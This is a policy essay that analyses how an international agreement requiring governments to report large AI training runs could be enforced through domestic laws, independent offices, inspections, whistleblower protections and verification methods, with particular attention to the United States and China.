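If five of the eight members comply fully, two partly and one not at all, s is 4/8, or 0.5, and the score is 75 per cent. If all eight complied partly, the score would be 50 per cent, even though none of them had kept the promise. The group's average score across all subjects is roughly 75 per cent, but because partial compliance counts towards it, this doesn't mean that governments kept three-quarters of their promises.

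The method has particular weaknesses for AI. Leaders often promise to "advance discussions" or "promote" safe AI, so the analysts have to decide what counts as keeping the promise, and a speech or a workshop may earn a good score. They rely on public information, which leaves out military and intelligence work. The scores also don't separate what governments did because of a promise from what they would have done anyway. All seven countries were already funding AI safety or standards work for their own reasons, so a high score may reflect promises that were easy to keep, a problem Downs and colleagues warned about in treaties generally.

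At their June 2024 summit in Italy, G7 leaders supported a system for companies to report how they followed the group's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened the system in February 2025, and about twenty companies and other organisations had published reports by that spring. The G7 delivered what it had promised, but companies could choose whether to take part, and nobody independently checked their reports.

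Ministers from 27 countries and the EU made a more specific promise in Seoul in May 2024. They said they would work on thresholds at which the risks from an AI model become severe, and develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris summit's declaration contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain didn't sign it. By then the American president had changed and France, as host, had moved the focus from safety to investment. No government seems to have faced any consequences at home or abroad for missing the deadline.

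## How could an agreement on advanced AI make use of domestic institutions?

Suppose several governments, including those of the United States and China, agree to tell one another about every AI training run that will use more than 10^25 computing operations. Each government must report a run 30 days before it starts, naming the developer, the site and the expected amount of computing. The agreement bans nothing, but outsiders could show that a government had broken it by finding an unreported run above the threshold. With most of the AI promises of 2026, outsiders could not show a breach.

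*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling advanced AI internationally. Four would ban training above a set limit, but the limit varies a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A duty to report should be easier to agree on than a ban.

One of the eight, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a full draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards such systems. An accompanying sketch of earlier stages includes one in which the two countries notify each other of major training runs, much as in the hypothetical agreement.

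### One rule, three governments

A government might hide a training run to protect a military lead or a favoured company. According to the inequality given at the start, it does so when its gain, G, exceeds q(E + F), where q is the chance of discovery and E and F are the losses at home and abroad. The table sets G at 10, and all the numbers are invented.

| Government | q | E | F | q(E + F) | What it does |
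|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open state | 0.6 | 15 | 10 | 15 | Reports the run |
| Closed state | 0.2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | Hides it |
| Closed state with foreign inspectors | 0.7 | 5 | 10 | 10.5 | Reports it, but only just |
| Defiant state, open but with voters who welcome the breach | 0.6 | −5 | 10 | 3 | Hides it |

The closed state and the defiant state both expect to lose 3 if they break the agreement, but inspectors would change only the closed state's decision, because the defiant state gains from breaking it even if everyone sees. The defiant state's partners could threaten it with heavier losses, but with q at 0.6 they would have to raise F from 10 to about 22. Otherwise, someone within the country has to be able to stop the government from breaking the agreement.

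A legislature can't veto a breach it doesn't know about, so an agreement on advanced AI needs to ensure that a government can't hide a training run without the cooperation of people who might refuse, such as legislators, officials and engineers.

### Putting the duty into national law

A vote in the legislature would give partners some evidence that the promise had support, but it wouldn't stop the defiant state's president from leaving, as the American withdrawal from the UN climate convention shows. A reporting law passed at the same time would do more, because companies and government laboratories would have to report large runs to a national office whether or not the country stayed in the agreement. The president couldn't end that duty without the legislature.

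Scher and colleagues point to two American precedents. Congress passed a law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A president who left the protocol would still be bound by the Clean Air Act.

The law's effect would depend on its wording. If it applied only while the country was a member, it would lapse when the country withdrew. If it let the president grant waivers, it would be as fragile as American sanctions relief for Iran. It should also require the office to send the reports abroad or publish them, since a president who had left the agreement could otherwise keep them secret.

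Legislators will want concessions in return for approving an agreement. The Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and the 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A similar exemption in an AI law could cover the training runs that other governments most want to know about.

Another drawback of a law that survives withdrawal is that American companies would still have to disclose their plans if China stopped reporting. Congress could include a way to suspend the duty, but it should keep that decision for itself. Otherwise, a president who wanted to leave the agreement could suspend the duty by accusing China of cheating.

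The law would add less protection in a parliamentary state where one party has a large majority, because the government could repeal it within weeks. In China it wouldn't restrain the top leadership, but it would give central officials a rule to enforce against companies.

### Notice and consent before leaving

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that members of an agreement capping the computing used for training be able to leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events occur. Four months is roughly the fastest that anyone has built a leading AI data centre, so a member that saw an outsider start construction could leave in time to stay ahead.

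Scher and colleagues want a country to give 12 months' notice before it withdraws. During that year it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. If it later seemed to be working on superintelligence, other countries could sabotage its facilities or, as a last resort, bomb them. Such threats would raise F enormously, but few legislatures would approve a treaty on those terms, and the threats would be out of proportion to a duty to report.

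Neither proposal gives legislatures a role in withdrawal. The draft treaty lets a country withdraw if "it decides" that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, without specifying who in the country decides. Governments could instead agree that a withdrawal notice is valid only if it comes with proof that the legislature approved it. The Vienna Convention would allow such a clause.

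Presidents would probably resist the idea, and American negotiators could fairly object that it would bind only their side, since China's legislature wouldn't refuse Xi Jinping. They might ask China for something equally hard to give in return, such as letting inspectors stay throughout the notice period.

### The trouble with renewal dates

Time limits were one of Cowhey's five devices for making Congress willing to trust a president with new powers. They also suit a technology whose risks are hard to foresee. Finke proposes an initial term of five years, in which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the agreement's restrictions. If members couldn't agree on its conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

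Finke acknowledges that companies expecting an agreement to lapse would spend its last years preparing to expand, and that lobbyists could plan their campaigns around the expiry date. A fixed term also undermines the legislature's veto. If the agreement ends unless everyone renews it, the defiant state's president can get out without anyone's consent by waiting for it to expire. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and neither Congress nor the Russian parliament had to vote.

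The agreement would be safer if it continued unless members decided to end it, and if they reviewed it regularly. The draft treaty has unlimited duration and a review conference every three years. An outdated rule could survive because members can't agree on how to replace it, although that matters less for a reporting duty than for a ban.

### An office that has to pass the reports on

A president can hide a training run with one instruction if companies report to the president's own staff. Hiding it requires more people to take part if companies report instead to an office with its own budget, a head protected from dismissal and a legal duty to forward what it receives, and some of those people may refuse or disclose the breach.

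Arms control treaties have usually relied on less independent institutions. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the United States created in 1988 to carry out the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It trained American inspectors and escorted foreign ones around American sites, but it was part of the Defense Department. The draft AI treaty would have each country create or empower an agency to enforce limits on research, but doesn't require the agency to be independent.

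According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), neither the United States nor China yet has an institution that combines the technical capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security. An office without that authority might never learn about military training runs, but either government would be hard to persuade to give it to an office that answers to nobody in the security services. Legal independence can also fail in practice. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several American agencies that Congress had designed to be independent.

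The office could publish a list every three months of the training runs it knows about and their size. Opposition politicians, journalists and rival companies could then ask about gaps. Companies often have a good idea of what their competitors are training. Under the draft treaty, governments update their registers of AI chips every 90 days, but they send them to the coalition's technical body, whose director decides what to release to the public. That does little to inform the voters and legislators who could hold a government to its promise.

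Publishing the timing and size of a run can reveal a company's plans. The office could reduce this harm by sending reports to other governments before a run and publishing them some months after it. Published reports also can't replace outside checks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the same point about developers' reports on their own models.

### How the agreement could fail inside China

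The inequality treats a government as one decision-maker, but in China, as elsewhere, the agreement could fail even if the national leadership meant to keep it.

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators that are adequately independent of politicians. China doesn't have such regulators and is very unlikely to create them. Its agencies tend to enforce rules strictly when the leadership wants them to and unevenly when it doesn't. In November 2020 they halted a huge share sale by the financial company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. An AI regulator without independence could come under pressure from a leading laboratory and its political allies to overlook unreported training runs.

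Local governments are a second weak point. Officials win promotion partly by attracting investment and raising growth, so those in a city with a successful AI laboratory have reason to protect it. Suppose a city's leader would gain 4 by helping the laboratory hide a training run and lose 20 if Beijing found out. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 2, which is less than the gain. Beijing could then breach the agreement despite having signed it in good faith, a version of what Putnam called involuntary defection.

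Something similar happened after China launched a campaign against air pollution in 2013. Local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. Enforcement improved when the central government sent its own inspectors, who bypassed local officials. If central inspectors raised the chance of discovery to 30 per cent in the AI example, the city leader's expected loss would rise to 6, and the leader would no longer benefit from helping the laboratory.

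Companies might also evade the rule without any official's help. A laboratory could train several models, each just below the threshold, and then combine them into a more capable system. Laboratories anywhere could try this, but Chinese technology companies often have weak internal oversight and face fierce competition. The agreement should therefore count related training runs together toward the threshold.

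The national leadership could also change its mind. China still struggles to make the most advanced chips in large numbers, so access to foreign technology gives it a reason to cooperate. If it became self-sufficient, F might fall from 10 to 5. Even if inspectors kept q at 0.7, the closed state's expected loss would then be 7, less than the 10 it would gain by hiding the run. Its partners would need to offer something else it would hate to lose, such as a share in the benefits of jointly developed AI. The same reasoning applies to the United States, which has even less to fear from being cut off.

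An agreement with China is still possible despite these problems. International inspectors already visit civilian nuclear sites there and work with Chinese agencies that answer to Party-led ministries. An AI agreement could work without independent regulators if it required competent ones, central inspection teams and access for foreigners. It could also offer equipment and training to local authorities, which would be a tactful way to bring more outsiders into the system.

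### Protecting people who talk

Insiders have uncovered violations that inspectors missed. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and that an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. But insiders can take a long time to come forward. The first important defector from the Soviet programme left in 1989, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.

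The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose 200 people know about a hidden training run and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. If legal protection doubles each person's chance to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one report rises to 87 per cent. If only 20 people know, the same protection raises it from about 10 to 18 per cent. A small, loyal team could therefore still hide a run fairly safely.

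The draft treaty has strong protections for whistleblowers. It forbids retaliation, cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop people from reporting a violation, and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The EU's AI Act already extends existing European protections to people who report breaches of it. Demand for ways to report violations may be considerable. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government in July 2026 to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

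A government could see asylum for whistleblowers as an invitation to its scientists to defect. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so the national office would need to check them before accusing anyone. In the closed state, people may not trust any domestic channel, so the most useful channel would probably lead to an office abroad. Using it would still be a serious risk.

### Can anyone find a hidden training run?

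In May 2026 the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argued for talking to China without signing any agreement. The institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, contends that outsiders couldn't tell whether an AI research programme complied with a treaty. Negotiators in 1922 could limit warships by tonnage, but the institute sees no equivalent measure for AI.

That is largely true of new algorithms, which a few people can develop on ordinary computers. The draft treaty would ban some of this research, but the ban would be very hard to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to try. The objection is weaker against a duty to report large runs, because those need thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment.

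Koopmanschap and Barten measured data centre size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts, as much as a small town, and usually has cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can look like a supermarket or hospital from above, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

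These figures assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out. At half their top speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 23 days to reach 10^25 operations. A determined government might therefore complete a run it should have reported, and R Street is right that this could go unnoticed.

Detection is also easier in an open country. Satellites can observe a country without its permission, but flying aircraft over it requires access to its airspace, and getting records of electricity use requires the cooperation of its power companies. Epoch AI, a research institute, has used public sources to attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. It identifies individual sites partly from building permits and company documents, which are harder to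 get in a closed state. For these reasons, the closed state in the table has a q of only 0.2 and needs foreign inspectors.

The draft treaty provides for inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But its governing council must approve each inspection unanimously, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes against it. Even so, no country requested one in the first 25 years, perhaps because openly accusing another government is a serious step. Routine visits to declared sites would be less provocative.

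At those sites, inspectors need to learn how much computing took place without learning much else, or the security risks could outweigh the benefits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one possible method. Equipment at the edge of a data centre records a coded fingerprint of everything that goes in or out, and when it did so. The operator can later show that the work it declared would have produced the same fingerprints. Inspectors could use this method to catch a false report from a known site, but not to find a secret site.

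Even good verification methods won't work for every commitment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices face severe political obstacles. Governments have a better chance of verifying a rule about large data centres than of verifying the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

### AI agents that refuse to break the treaty

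AI agents might provide the veto that the defiant state lacks. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments use AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Under the hypothetical agreement, an agent managing a government's data centre would refuse to start a run above the threshold until the government had reported it. This check could also work in a closed state, because it wouldn't depend on a court or parliament.

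A government would have difficulty proving to other governments that the agent is in charge. It could keep a second agent without the restriction, or have engineers start the run themselves, so its partners would still need to detect hidden activity. The proposal also focuses on agents that states use, while private companies do most of the largest training runs.

The agent would also have to interpret the treaty. Suppose a laboratory plans three related runs of 4 × 10^24 operations each. Each run is below the threshold, but together they exceed it, so the agent would have to decide whether to count them together. The article suggests that agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation, or that governments could set up a special body to settle such questions. Somebody must also be able to switch off the restriction after a lawful withdrawal. If the president alone can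 do that, the agent won't restrain a president who wants to leave.

### Would an agreement help rivals?

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in their Lawfare article *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that any limits the United States accepts will let other countries catch up, because authoritarian governments won't comply. They also doubt that companies would give inspectors enough access to their models, data and code.

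The table supports part of this. Without inspectors, the open state reports its runs and the closed state hides its own, so the agreement would give the closed state information without getting any in return. The open state could protect itself by sending reports only after inspectors had begun work in the closed state. The Soviet Union's record under the 1987 missile treaty shows that McBride and Thierer go too far in claiming that agreements will never bind illiberal states.

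Their argument is also weaker against a reporting requirement than against a ban, because companies could still train whatever they liked. A rival might still benefit from learning that an American company was planning an unusually large run, and could respond by starting a bigger one. A reporting law could compel companies to give inspectors access, and inspectors who only had to confirm the amount of computing wouldn't need to study a model's code. The draft treaty goes much further, requiring a company to disclose all its training code and data for any run above 10^22 operations.

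R Street argues that by the time Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, the other members had built their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. But the treaty was not the main reason the American navy was smaller than it could have been. The United States hadn't built all the ships the treaty allowed, and Congress passed a law in 1934 to make up the shortfall. Japan also had to give two years' notice, so the others had some warning.

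### Can legislatures keep up?

The first START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of on-and-off negotiation. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention more than four years after the United States signed it. AI changes much faster than that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

If that continued for four years, a model that needed 10^25 operations at the start would need about 1/81 as many at the end. After nine years it would need about 5 × 10^20, or nearly 20,000 times fewer than at the start. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform that many operations in roughly nine hours. A threshold that was sensible when talks began could be useless by the time legislatures approved it.

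Governments can partly avoid this by asking legislatures to approve the duty to report and leaving the exact threshold to a technical body. Under the draft treaty, the head of that body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it.

This faster process would let the United States and China tighten the rules for every member without another vote in any parliament, but national courts might not enforce the changes. In 2006 an American appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce. A company could make the same argument if an international body lowered the reporting threshold.

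A national law could deal with both problems. It might let the national office lower the threshold by up to two-thirds a year, in line with the estimated trend, and give the legislature 60 days to object. The change would then have a basis in domestic law, and legislators would have to act only if they disagreed. The threshold can't keep falling forever, though, because after about seven years of full two-thirds cuts it would be below 10^22 operations, and the office would be collecting reports from people with a few dozen chips.

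Some of the work can begin before ratification. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments could test the fingerprinting method at one data centre each, or exchange sample reports on completed runs. Negotiators would then find out whether inspectors learn too much, or whether the reports contain too little to be useful, before asking any legislature to vote.
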